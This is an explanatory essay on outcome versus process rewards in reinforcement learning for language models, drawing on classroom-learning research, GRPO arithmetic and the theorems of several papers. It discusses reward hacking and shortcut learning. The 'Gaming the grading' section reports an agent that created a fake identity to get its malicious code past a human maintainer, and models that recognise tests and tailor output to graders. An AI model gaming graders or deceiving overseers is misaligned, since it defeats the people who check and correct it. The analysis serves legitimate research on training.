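# Outcome rewards, process rewards and whether models learn concepts or shortcuts

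## Rewarding the answer, rewarding the steps, and what counts as learning a concept

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and shifting it towards those that scored higher. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at mathematics, programming and other work that takes several steps. Developers can score attempts with an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final result passes a check, or a *process reward*, which depends on the quality of the intermediate steps.

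Teachers face a similar choice between rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps when they mark exams. Education researchers have warned since the 1970s that pressure for results makes pupils learn superficially, which would suggest rewarding models for their steps. Some researchers agree, while others think pupils are a poor guide to models. The comparison is difficult partly because the two fields use similar words for different things. For example, "deep learning" refers to a kind of neural network in machine learning and a way of studying in education.

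### The training loop and the two rewards

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks for reasoning models, describes the training loop. The trainer draws a question, and the model writes several candidate solutions. A *verifier*, the program or model that checks an output and issues the reward, returns 1 for a solution it judges correct and 0 for any other. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely, and the loop repeats with another question.

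*Tulu 3* (2024) gave this procedure its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relied on a second model that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the rest of the machinery and put a deterministic check in that model's place: a fixed payment if the answer is correct, nothing if it is not. With the payment set to 1, the outcome reward for a solution is

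$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a solution with $T$ steps, where step $t$ has the score $s_t$, the process reward is

$$R_{\text{process}} = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T .$$

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that now dominates RLVR, according to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026). The model writes a group of solutions to the same question, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* runs, and GRPO compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines whether training makes that solution more or less likely, and by how much.

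Under an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution gets the same advantage. If the answer is right, training reinforces every line, whether decisive, idle or mistaken. If every solution in the group fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With process rewards, *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Credit therefore varies within a solution, and a sound opening loses some credit when poor steps follow.

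The choice between outcome and process rewards is separate from the choice between a reward that a program computes and one that a trained model estimates. A trained model can grade final answers, and a program can sometimes check steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends programs wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, whereas a trained model only approximates the correct score and training can exploit its errors. These reasons for using programs don't by themselves favor outcome rewards over process rewards.

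*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that an outcome reward fits the formal definition of a process reward if one treats the entire solution as a single step. In practice, the two rewards differ in how finely the trainer divides the solution into steps and in what the step scores measure, which varies a good deal.

### Where step scores come from

People can supply the step labels. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a school word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something false, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After discarding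 about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the annotations are wrong even in PRM800K, the collection of steps that people carefully labelled for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

Step labels can be produced more cheaply by automatic estimation. In the method known as Math-Shepherd, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes, a model completes a solution several times from a given step. The step's label depends on whether those continuations reach the correct final answer, and nobody reads the step itself. *SCAN* (2025), which uses a version where one successful continuation is enough, notes that the label reflects the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that point rather than whether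 the step is correct. A process reward built on such estimates is therefore an indirect outcome reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise observes that these estimates remain anchored to the final answer.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes pipelines in which people label a small set and software expands it. In other, stricter pipelines, formal verification tools such as Z3 and Isabelle test the steps and produce the labels.

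Any of these labels can train a *process reward model* (PRM), a model that scores each step of a solution and can then replace the labeller on new solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that some researchers use the name for a model that estimates whether a step is correct, and others for a model that estimates whether the solution so far will end in a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues distinguished the two. Their outcome-supervised model also produced a score after every step, but it had learned from labels that recorded only the final answer. Step-by-step scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what labels the model was trained on.

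### The classroom terms

*Surface learning* means studying to reproduce material, and *deep learning*, in the educational sense, means studying to understand it. The terms come from reading experiments that Ference Marton and Roger Säljö published in Gothenburg in 1976. In *Approaches to Learning*, they describe how 30 students read a newspaper article on university reform, knowing that questions would follow. The article argued that if pass rates needed raising at all, universities should target measures at the groups with low rates. The experimenters asked the students what the article said and how they had gone about reading it, then sorted the answers into four levels, from A (the student grasped the argument for selective measures) to D (the student recalled only that groups differ).

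| How the student read | Level A or B | Level C or D |
|---|---|---|
| For the meaning (deep) | 9 | 0 |
| To memorise the text (surface) | 1 | 13 |
| Unclear | 6 | 1 |

The students' ways of reading match their levels of understanding almost too closely, and Marton and Säljö acknowledge one reason. When they sorted the students' accounts of their reading, they were looking for differences that would correspond to those levels. But they cite later studies that assessed the two separately and found the same relation. The experiment is also narrower than its fame suggests, because it compared ways of reading and did not vary any reward.

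A pupil with a *performance goal* aims to show ability or outdo others, while one with a *mastery goal* aims to become competent at the task. The psychologist Carol Dweck did much to establish this distinction, and later researchers accepted that a pupil can hold both goals at once. An *extrinsic reward* is something separate from an activity that a person gets for doing it, such as a prize or a grade. *Intrinsic motivation* is wanting to do the activity for its own sake.

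The comparison with models tends to confuse three things that these terms separate: the pupil's goal, the reward, and what the teacher checks. "Outcome" and "process" describe only what the teacher checks. A teacher can check every line of working without giving a reward, and a school can pay for test scores even though some of the pupils it pays want to understand the subject anyway. A gold star for good working is as extrinsic as a gold star for the right answer, so evidence that extrinsic rewards reduce interest, or that performance goals are associated with rote study, does not by itself favour process rewards over outcome rewards.

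In one of two further Gothenburg-style experiments that Marton and Säljö describe, Fransson (1977) told some students, but not others, that they would have to report on a text in front of a video camera. This affected how they read less than whether they felt interested, threatened or anxious. Some who expected the camera stayed calm, while some who didn't became very nervous. External pressure and the student's own motive are evidently separate variables.

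In the other experiment, Marton (1976) tried to produce deep reading by prescribing its steps. He randomly assigned 30 students to two groups and had one group answer questions between the sections of a textbook chapter. The questions were like those deep readers had been found to ask themselves, about what the parts were, how they related, and what each said in a sentence or two. The group without questions remembered more, scoring 45.7 against 34.5 immediately afterwards and 30.2 against 21.0 about two months later. Although no prize was at stake, the students with questions knew what kind of questions to expect and had worked out that they could answer them by skimming for something to mention.

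In RLVR the verifier's check determines the reward, so two of the three matters are the same. Neither formula contains a term for a goal. Whether anything inside a model works as a goal does in a pupil is a separate question, and the fact that both get rewards doesn't settle it.

### Concepts and shortcuts

Understanding is hard to observe in a child and harder in a neural network, so it helps to define what has been learned by how the learner performs when tasks change. A learner has acquired a *concept* when it still succeeds after changes that leave the structure of the task intact. A *shortcut* is a rule that succeeds on the rewarded tasks but fails when their incidental features change. *Transfer* is the application of what was learned to tasks unlike those practised. These definitions apply to both pupils and models, but somebody must decide which features are incidental, and a rule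 that has worked after every change so far may still fail after the next one.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made "shortcut learning" a standard term in machine learning. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Its example is a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their locations. Sorting by location and sorting by shape fitted the training pictures equally well, so nothing in those pictures could have shown that shape was the intended criterion.

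Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to the way some pupils study. In their example, Alice has immersed herself in Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob learned the chapter by rote the night before the exam. The exam question is how many elephants Hannibal had, and Bob does better. They write that Bob's surface learning "fulfils the characteristics of shortcut learning" because it looks like good performance but fails under more general tests. They add that Bob is unlikely to change how he studies while he keeps getting good grades.

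They attribute Bob's success to a narrow test, and the remedy they borrow from education is to replace multiple-choice questions with essays, which students who learn by rote tend to fail. Essays would test Bob's final answers more thoroughly, but the authors don't propose grading how he studied. They compare Bob to a model because each learned something other than what was intended. The comparison leaves open whether rewarding steps would help either of them learn what was intended.

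### An example with four lucky fractions

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, and so gets the right answer, 1/4, by a nonsensical method. Crossing out the shared digit also gives the right answer for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. In his foreword to *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* by Ekhad (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells how the writer Haim Shapira once "simplified" 16/64 in front of a probability course for engineers.

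Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, give the condition for any number base. In ordinary decimal notation, let the numerator have the digits $a$ and $b$ and the denominator the digits $b$ and $c$. Crossing out $b$ does no harm exactly when

$$(10a + b)\,c = a\,(10b + c).$$

For 16/64, the equation is 16 × 4 = 1 × 64, which is true. There are 720 fractions of this pattern whose digits are nonzero and not all the same, and the equation holds for four of them. It fails for 12/24, where crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

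Suppose practice consists of the four lucky fractions. An outcome reward gives the crossing-out trick full marks, $R = 1$, every time. A sound step check gives the crossing-out a score of 0. It also gives the answer 0, under the rule of Uesato and colleagues that everything after the first mistake counts as incorrect, so $R = 0$ every time. They call a correct final answer reached through at least one wrong step a *trace error*. A pupil who divides top and bottom by their common factor gets full marks under either scheme.

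The same applies to training a model. Suppose it writes four solutions to 16/64. Two cross out the sixes, one divides top and bottom by 16, and one arrives at 1/3. The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73, so training reinforces each solution that crosses out the sixes exactly as strongly as the one that divides by 16.

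Step scores fix this only if they measure whether each step is sound. An automatic method like Math-Shepherd's would generate continuations from the line "16/64 = 1/4" and check whether they end in the right answer. They nearly always would, so the method would label crossing out the 6s as a good step, and a PRM trained on such labels would tend to reward it.

Testing a learner on 12/24 after practice shows which of the two rules it has learned, whichever reward it was trained with. The practice set could also have included 12/24, where the trick would not have earned even an outcome reward. If the practice fractions were drawn at random from all 720, the trick would earn an outcome reward about once in 180 attempts.

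## The case for rewarding the steps

A teacher who catches a pupil crossing out the sixes will probably start marking the working as well as the answer. The argument from the classroom extends that reaction to language models:

1. Pressure for results makes pupils learn superficially.
2. Training a model on its answers is pressure for results.
3. So developers should reward the steps.

The conclusion also assumes that models respond to pressure for results roughly as pupils do, and that rewarding the steps removes the problem rather than moving it. The second assumption could fail, because a pupil who gets marks for showing their working can learn to write whatever working gets marks. Classroom experiments are needed to test whether pressure makes pupils superficial. The claim about training is also ambiguous. Training on answers makes rewarded behaviour more common, but that is very different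 from the nervousness that Fransson saw in some students.

In online discussions of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward, people compare a model that games its tests to a pupil who crams or cheats. The best-known technical defences of process rewards don't use this comparison, and some of the people who do would rather change what the test means to the learner than grade the working. Geirhos and colleagues compared shortcut learning to Bob's cramming, but they wanted a better exam.

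OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gives two other reasons for rewarding steps: the model solves more problems, and it learns to produce reasoning that people endorse. Uesato and colleagues mention education as a possible use for such models, where an answer without an intelligible explanation can leave a student more confused. These arguments do not depend on the classroom evidence.

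### Missing outcomes and gamed measures

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) is an early statement of the case from Ought, a research organisation that was developing Elicit, an AI research assistant. The paper places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, designers divide a task into understandable parts and supervise each reasoning step directly. At the other, training optimises the whole system end to end, and people supervise only the final result. This distinction is broader than the one between process and outcome rewards because it also concerns how engineers build a system.

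One argument for rewarding the steps is that many important tasks have no outcome to check, or none that arrives in time. A developer can't wait thirty years to reward a thirty-year forecast, and much of policy, planning and theoretical research has the same difficulty. But people often trust a result because they trust how someone reached it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, even though they hadn't watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought gives the example of a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer defines the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each one studied similar people, was a randomised trial, and has an acceptable risk of bias. A supervisor can judge each of these steps without knowing whether the supplements help.

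Outcome measures can also be gamed, because they are proxies that don't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising the measure. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easier way to raise it, Ought expects that to happen eventually. A system might avoid this if people understood the role of every component and rewarded each one for doing its own job. Uesato and colleagues make a related point about an assistant that could nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A reward for total satisfaction would encourage this nudging, but if people score each action separately, the assistant gets no later reward for it. They offer this as a reason that nobody had yet tested empirically.

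These arguments are weaker for school maths problems, where a program can check the answer. A lack of outcomes is a good reason to use process rewards, but it doesn't show which reward is better when a developer can use either. The argument about gaming assumes that a judge of steps is harder to fool than a judge of results. That is plausible if the judges are people who understand each step, but much less plausible if the judge is a model trained on rough labels.

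Ought acknowledges what it calls "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". In both computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems that did much better on standard benchmarks replaced earlier, more structured ones. Ought also concedes that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any one metric. In 2022 it thought either approach could still prevail, but it feared that outcome-based systems would be hard to replace once people had built around them, so it wanted to develop process-based systems early. Outcome-based training has gained ground since then. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that RLVR had emerged in 2025 as the "de facto new major stage" in training language models.

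### Two early experiments on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For their most outcome-based method, they put five worked examples in the model's prompt and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated this for up to five rounds. For their most process-based method, they trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written.

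For each test problem, each model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The table gives trace errors as a share of correct final answers. The ranges in brackets run from errors both human raters marked to errors at least one marked.

| Training | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
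| Imitated people's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Rewarded for answers | Reward model with answer labels | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitated people's solutions | Reward model with answer labels | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitated people's solutions | Reward model with step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from a reward model with answer labels | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
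| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from a reward model with step labels | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Rewarding answers produced nearly as many correct answers as imitation did, and it needed only one to four tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds. But a fifth of its correct answers had a mistake in the steps, compared with about a ninth for imitation. These estimates are noisy, since they rest on 200 correctly answered problems per model and the raters' ranges overlap widely.

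The model rewarded for correct answers and the model that imitated people also differed in more than the reward, because the first was trained on its own solutions and the second on human ones. The last two rows are a fairer test, because both models began with the same imitation training and differed mainly in whether the reward model was trained on answer labels or step labels. In that test, step labels made no visible difference to the answers or the steps.

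Answer labels could do this well because the reward model trained on them came to agree with people's judgments of the steps. It matched those judgments 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels themselves only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. They expect the two kinds of feedback to diverge more where bad behaviour can be rewarded, for example where a model can raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

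A wrong step is not always a sign of a shortcut. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The answer-trained model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". Despite the nonsensical explanation, the same calculation would presumably work with different numbers.

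Unfamiliar problems are a better test of whether a model has learned a shortcut. The researchers tested their models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset. Every model got between 60% and 70% of them wrong, and there was no noticeable trend by type of supervision.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* reported a clearer advantage for step labels, using a stronger model, many more labels and the full range of MATH problems. OpenAI's researchers trained a PRM on about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions by a version of GPT-4. They also trained an outcome reward model on whether final answers were correct. For each of 500 test problems, each reward model picked one solution from a large pool, and a program checked its final answer. The PRM's picks were correct 78.2% of the time, and its lead over the outcome reward model widened as the pool grew. *AI capabilities can be significantly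 improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain at about 8%.

However, the two reward models had trained on different solutions. The process reward model's solutions, which people had labelled, were mostly convincing but wrong, while the outcome reward model had trained on a random sample about ten times as large. The researchers therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the large process reward model did the labelling instead of people, and every small reward model trained on the same solutions. Those trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every quantity of data.

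Part of the benefit seems to come from catching correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. A reward model trained on the large PRM's judgments of whether whole solutions were correct still did better than one trained on checks of the final answer. The researchers also think the amount of supervision explains the near-tie in the earlier experiment, since in their own data a little step supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

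The process reward model kept its advantage on recent American school exams and mathematics competitions that could not have been in the models' training data. It picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The outcome reward model did worse than the majority vote in calculus, chemistry and physics.

This is good evidence that step labels make a better grader. But the researchers chose to leave reinforcement learning for later work, so the model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed. OpenAI's announcement obscures this when it describes training a model by "rewarding each correct step". The experiment doesn't show that a model rewarded by the better grader would learn better methods. The scores also depend on final answers, so they don't count wrong steps.

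The paper also reports a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method performs better. The better performance is a finding, but the paper only argues that process supervision should be safer, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. A commenter on the forum post *Alignment impact* objected that the experiments improved capabilities and did not explore safety.

### A theorem about shortcuts

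*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) gives a mathematical argument that outcome rewards favour shortcuts. It assumes that every problem combines a causal feature $C$, the logical structure that determines the right answer, with a shortcut feature $S$, a pattern that accompanies the right answer only in the training problems. The reward $R$ is an outcome reward.

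They assume that on the training problems

$$R \perp C \mid S .$$

This means that if you already know $S$, learning $C$ doesn't help predict the reward. This is true of the four lucky fractions. The crossing-out trick earns full marks on them every time, so using the common factor can't earn more.

They also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn:

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{opt}}(S;\epsilon) \ll \mathcal{C}_{\text{opt}}(C;\epsilon).$$

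$\mathcal{C}_{\text{opt}}$ is the smallest number of examples from which a randomly initialized model can learn a feature to within an error of $\epsilon$.

The theorem concludes that outcome training admits a solution in which the model's internal representation of a problem, $Z^*$, is roughly a function of the shortcut, $Z^* \approx h(S)$. For such a representation,

$$I(Z^*; C \mid S) = 0 .$$

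The left side measures how much information the representation contains about the true structure beyond what the shortcut already provides. If the shortcut predicts the reward only approximately, this quantity is small instead of zero.

The proof starts from the fact that $S$ predicts the reward as well as $S$ and $C$ together do. A representation built from $S$ alone can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward. Representations that also encode $C$ earn about the same reward but take more learning, so training favours the one built from $S$. Anything computed from $S$ alone can't contain information about $C$ that $S$ lacks, so the conditional information is zero.

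Most of this follows almost directly from the definitions. The proof assumes its most substantial claim, that training favours whatever is easier to learn, rather than deriving it from the training algorithm. There is other evidence that gradient-based training generally tends towards simple solutions, but the tendency may be weaker in a language model, which has already trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. By then, dividing by a common factor may be as easy for it as crossing out digits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result is weaker when the true method is comparatively simple.

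Another of their theorems explains why more of the same data wouldn't help. Let $\eta$ be the share of all problems on which the shortcut works, and $\delta$ a lower bound on the model's average loss on the rest. A model that relies on the shortcut then has an expected loss of at least

$$(1-\eta)\,\delta .$$

For crossing out digits, $\eta$ remains 4/720 however often the pupil practises the four fractions where it works. The paper accepts more varied data as a remedy alongside step checks. So even on its account, a developer could fight shortcuts with an outcome reward and more varied problems.

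To test the theory, Chen and colleagues took 500 problems from MATH and removed 28 that were unsolvable. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the rest under altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. An answer to a rewritten problem counted as correct only if it followed the altered rule.

| Model | Training | Ordinary rules | Altered rules | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
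| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 |

The differences are large and in the same direction for all three models. Outcome-trained models often restated the new rule but still calculated in the usual order. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, using problems where, for example, a plus sign stood for multiplication. In outcome-trained models, the classifiers could identify the symbol but did little better than chance at identifying the operation. They could identify the operation in the deeper layers of process-trained models, though this part of the study used a single run per model.

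The experiment probably doesn't measure shortcuts in the theorem's sense. Its "shortcut" is the standard order of operations, which is the correct method for every ordinary problem. Altering the order changes the structure of the task, so a model that fails may understand arithmetic but be bad at following a strange instruction. The paper treats this shortcut as needing almost no learning because the model knows it from earlier training, which doesn't fit a definition that measures learning from random parameters. The paper also doesn't describe the practice problems or step labels used in the two kinds of training, so it's hard to say what produced the difference.

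### Whether shortcuts fail the step check

Chen and colleagues have a separate theorem in favour of process rewards. Suppose a solution has $T$ steps and step $t$ earns the reward $R_t$. If the shortcut can't produce valid steps all the way through, and so fails the step check, then no model that maximises the process reward relies on the shortcut. They compare the losses of a model that uses it:

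$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outcome}}(S) \approx 0, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{process}}(S) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} H(R_t) \gg 0 .$$

$H(R_t)$ is the uncertainty about whether step $t$ will earn its reward. The shortcut predicts the final answer, so a model that relies on it loses nothing under an outcome reward. Under a process reward, the model's losses add up over the intermediate steps because the shortcut doesn't help with them.

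The theorem is true, but it assumes most of what is in dispute. A shortcut that fails the step check will obviously do badly when that check determines the reward, but people who doubt process rewards doubt that shortcuts will fail it. Crossing out the sixes, for example, would pass under labels like Math-Shepherd's. The proof acknowledges that a model using a shortcut would have to invent plausible-looking steps, but assumes that those steps earn nothing. A PRM might well reward them, since, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, models trained directly on a PRM's scores can exploit its systematic errors.

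The theorem about outcome training also applies to process rewards, because its proof doesn't depend on $R$ coming from the final answer. If $R$ is instead a step score, and $S$ is a feature of the writing that predicts the score as well as sound reasoning does but is easier to learn, then by the same argument process training will favour $S$.

Chen and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that the verifier can have its own shortcuts, as long as they don't overlap with the model's. That might be true when training begins. But training rewards the model whenever it happens on something the verifier wrongly accepts, so there is little reason to expect their errors to stay different. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that RLVR stopped models from gaming the reward for answers, but that PRMs bring the problem back by letting them game the reward for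 steps. It proposes checking the steps with programs instead. Where a program can do that reliably, it is much safer to assume that shortcuts fail.

### Gaming the grading

The worry about gaming has become more urgent since 2022. Paul Christiano, whom Ought credits with some of the ideas behind its case, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, says the underlying problem is that training rewards a high score instead of teaching a system to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading.

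Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, but a human maintainer was blocking it. The agent created a second identity that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the code. In another of the lectures, Christiano added that systems can recognise a test and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

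*你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (Zhong, 2026) reports more systematic evidence from a July 2026 OpenAI study. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which coding style the grader preferred, then measured how far the copies' code diverged. The divergence grew across successive stages of reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead set users' preferences against developers' and left the grader out, the divergence stayed near zero.

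This evidence supports Ought's concern about proxies, but it isn't specific to outcome rewards. A system that adjusts to its grader can also adjust to one that scores its steps. In the introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

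## The case for rewarding only the answer

One of the main reasons for rewarding only the answer is the worry that models will game the grader. A program can often check an answer, while scoring the steps usually takes a trained model, which may be easier to game. People who favour outcome rewards also argue that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding answers over enough problems should reward sound reasoning too.

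### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and GRPO compared their rewards. A solution earned an accuracy reward if its final answer was correct or its code passed the tests, and a format reward if it put its reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

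Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

The reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. It also used trained reward models for general questions that no program could check. It limited the ones that predict human preferences to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them seemed to lead to reward hacking.

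DeepSeek had tried PRMs early on and gave three reasons for dropping them. Single steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a trained step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the rest of training. The company found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions, which fits the results of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but thought they added too little during reinforcement learning to justify the extra compute. It also cautioned that its failures didn't prove the approach unworkable.

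The complaint about reward hacking applies to trained graders whether they score steps or answers, and DeepSeek avoided using them to grade answers on reasoning tasks as well. The company's account of its attempts with PRMs gives no figures, so it is better evidence of what one capable developer chose in 2025 than of how the methods compare.

DeepSeek acknowledges that two smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully on AIME problems when trained this way. It also regards large-scale training of this kind as an open problem for tasks without a reliable verifier, such as writing. Its case for outcome rewards therefore covers tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, which Ought's case for process rewards mostly leaves out.

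### When lucky guesses wash out

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct, one by a sound proof and one by a lucky guess. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \quad \text{(correct)}, \qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58 \quad \text{(wrong)}.$$

As with the crossed-out sixes, the guess gets the same reward as the proof. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct solution gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is largest when success is rare. A lone correct answer in a group of 16 gets about +3.87, so a lucky guess on a hard problem is reinforced very strongly.

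But a guess that succeeds on one problem will usually fail on the next, and training then makes it less likely. Suppose a shortcut works on a share $s$ of the practice problems, and a sound method, which the model doesn't yet carry out reliably, succeeds at a rate $a$. Their average outcome rewards across all the problems are $s$ and $a$, so training favours the sound method once $a$ exceeds $s$. The table shows the average advantages when $a$ = 0.6, if the model is equally likely to use either method on every problem.

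| Shortcut's success rate $s$ | Sound method | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

If the shortcut gives the right answer half the time ($s$ = 0.5), it gradually disappears during training. If $s$ = 0.9, the sound method earns more reward than the shortcut only once it is more than 90% reliable. Until then, training makes the model use the sound method less often, so the model gets less practice with it and may never reach that threshold unless the developer adds problems on which the shortcut fails.

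The rule that $a$ must exceed $s$ is a simplification. If the shortcut always works on some problems and never on others, GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation slightly favours the shortcut. With $a$ = 0.6, the shortcut can then win with a success rate between 0.55 and 0.6, depending on how often the model already uses it.

A more serious difficulty is that a model may learn to recognise where the shortcut works. It could then use the shortcut there and the sound method elsewhere, for an average reward of

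$$s + (1-s)\,a .$$

With $s$ = 0.5 and $a$ = 0.6 this is 0.8, better than the sound method alone. An outcome reward would favour this mixture even though the shortcut alone scores lower than the sound method alone. The mixture does no harm on familiar problems, but it fails when a new problem merely looks like one where the shortcut works.

### Does correct reasoning become more common?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn the hopeful version of this argument into a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a solution with correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for a solution with flawed reasoning. Let $c$ be the share of solutions whose reasoning is correct, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages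 approach

$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad \text{(correct reasoning)}, \qquad \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad \text{(flawed reasoning)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, and the group contains both right and wrong answers, training on answers alone makes correct reasoning more likely. The proof starts from the group's average reward, $c\alpha + (1-c)\beta$. Subtracting this average from $\alpha$ or $\beta$ gives the numerators. This is the same comparison as the one between $a$ and $s$, in different notation.

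The proof applies to any feature that correlates with right answers, not only to correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues put "long" and "short" in place of "correct" and "incorrect" to explain why DeepSeek's model wrote ever longer solutions. By the same argument, outcome rewards reinforce a shortcut when $s$ is high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may bring flawed habits from its earlier training that happen to give right answers, and that outcome rewards could then reinforce them. The theorem on shortcuts by Chen, Zhang and colleagues assumes roughly this case. The two theorems are consistent because they describe different practice problems.

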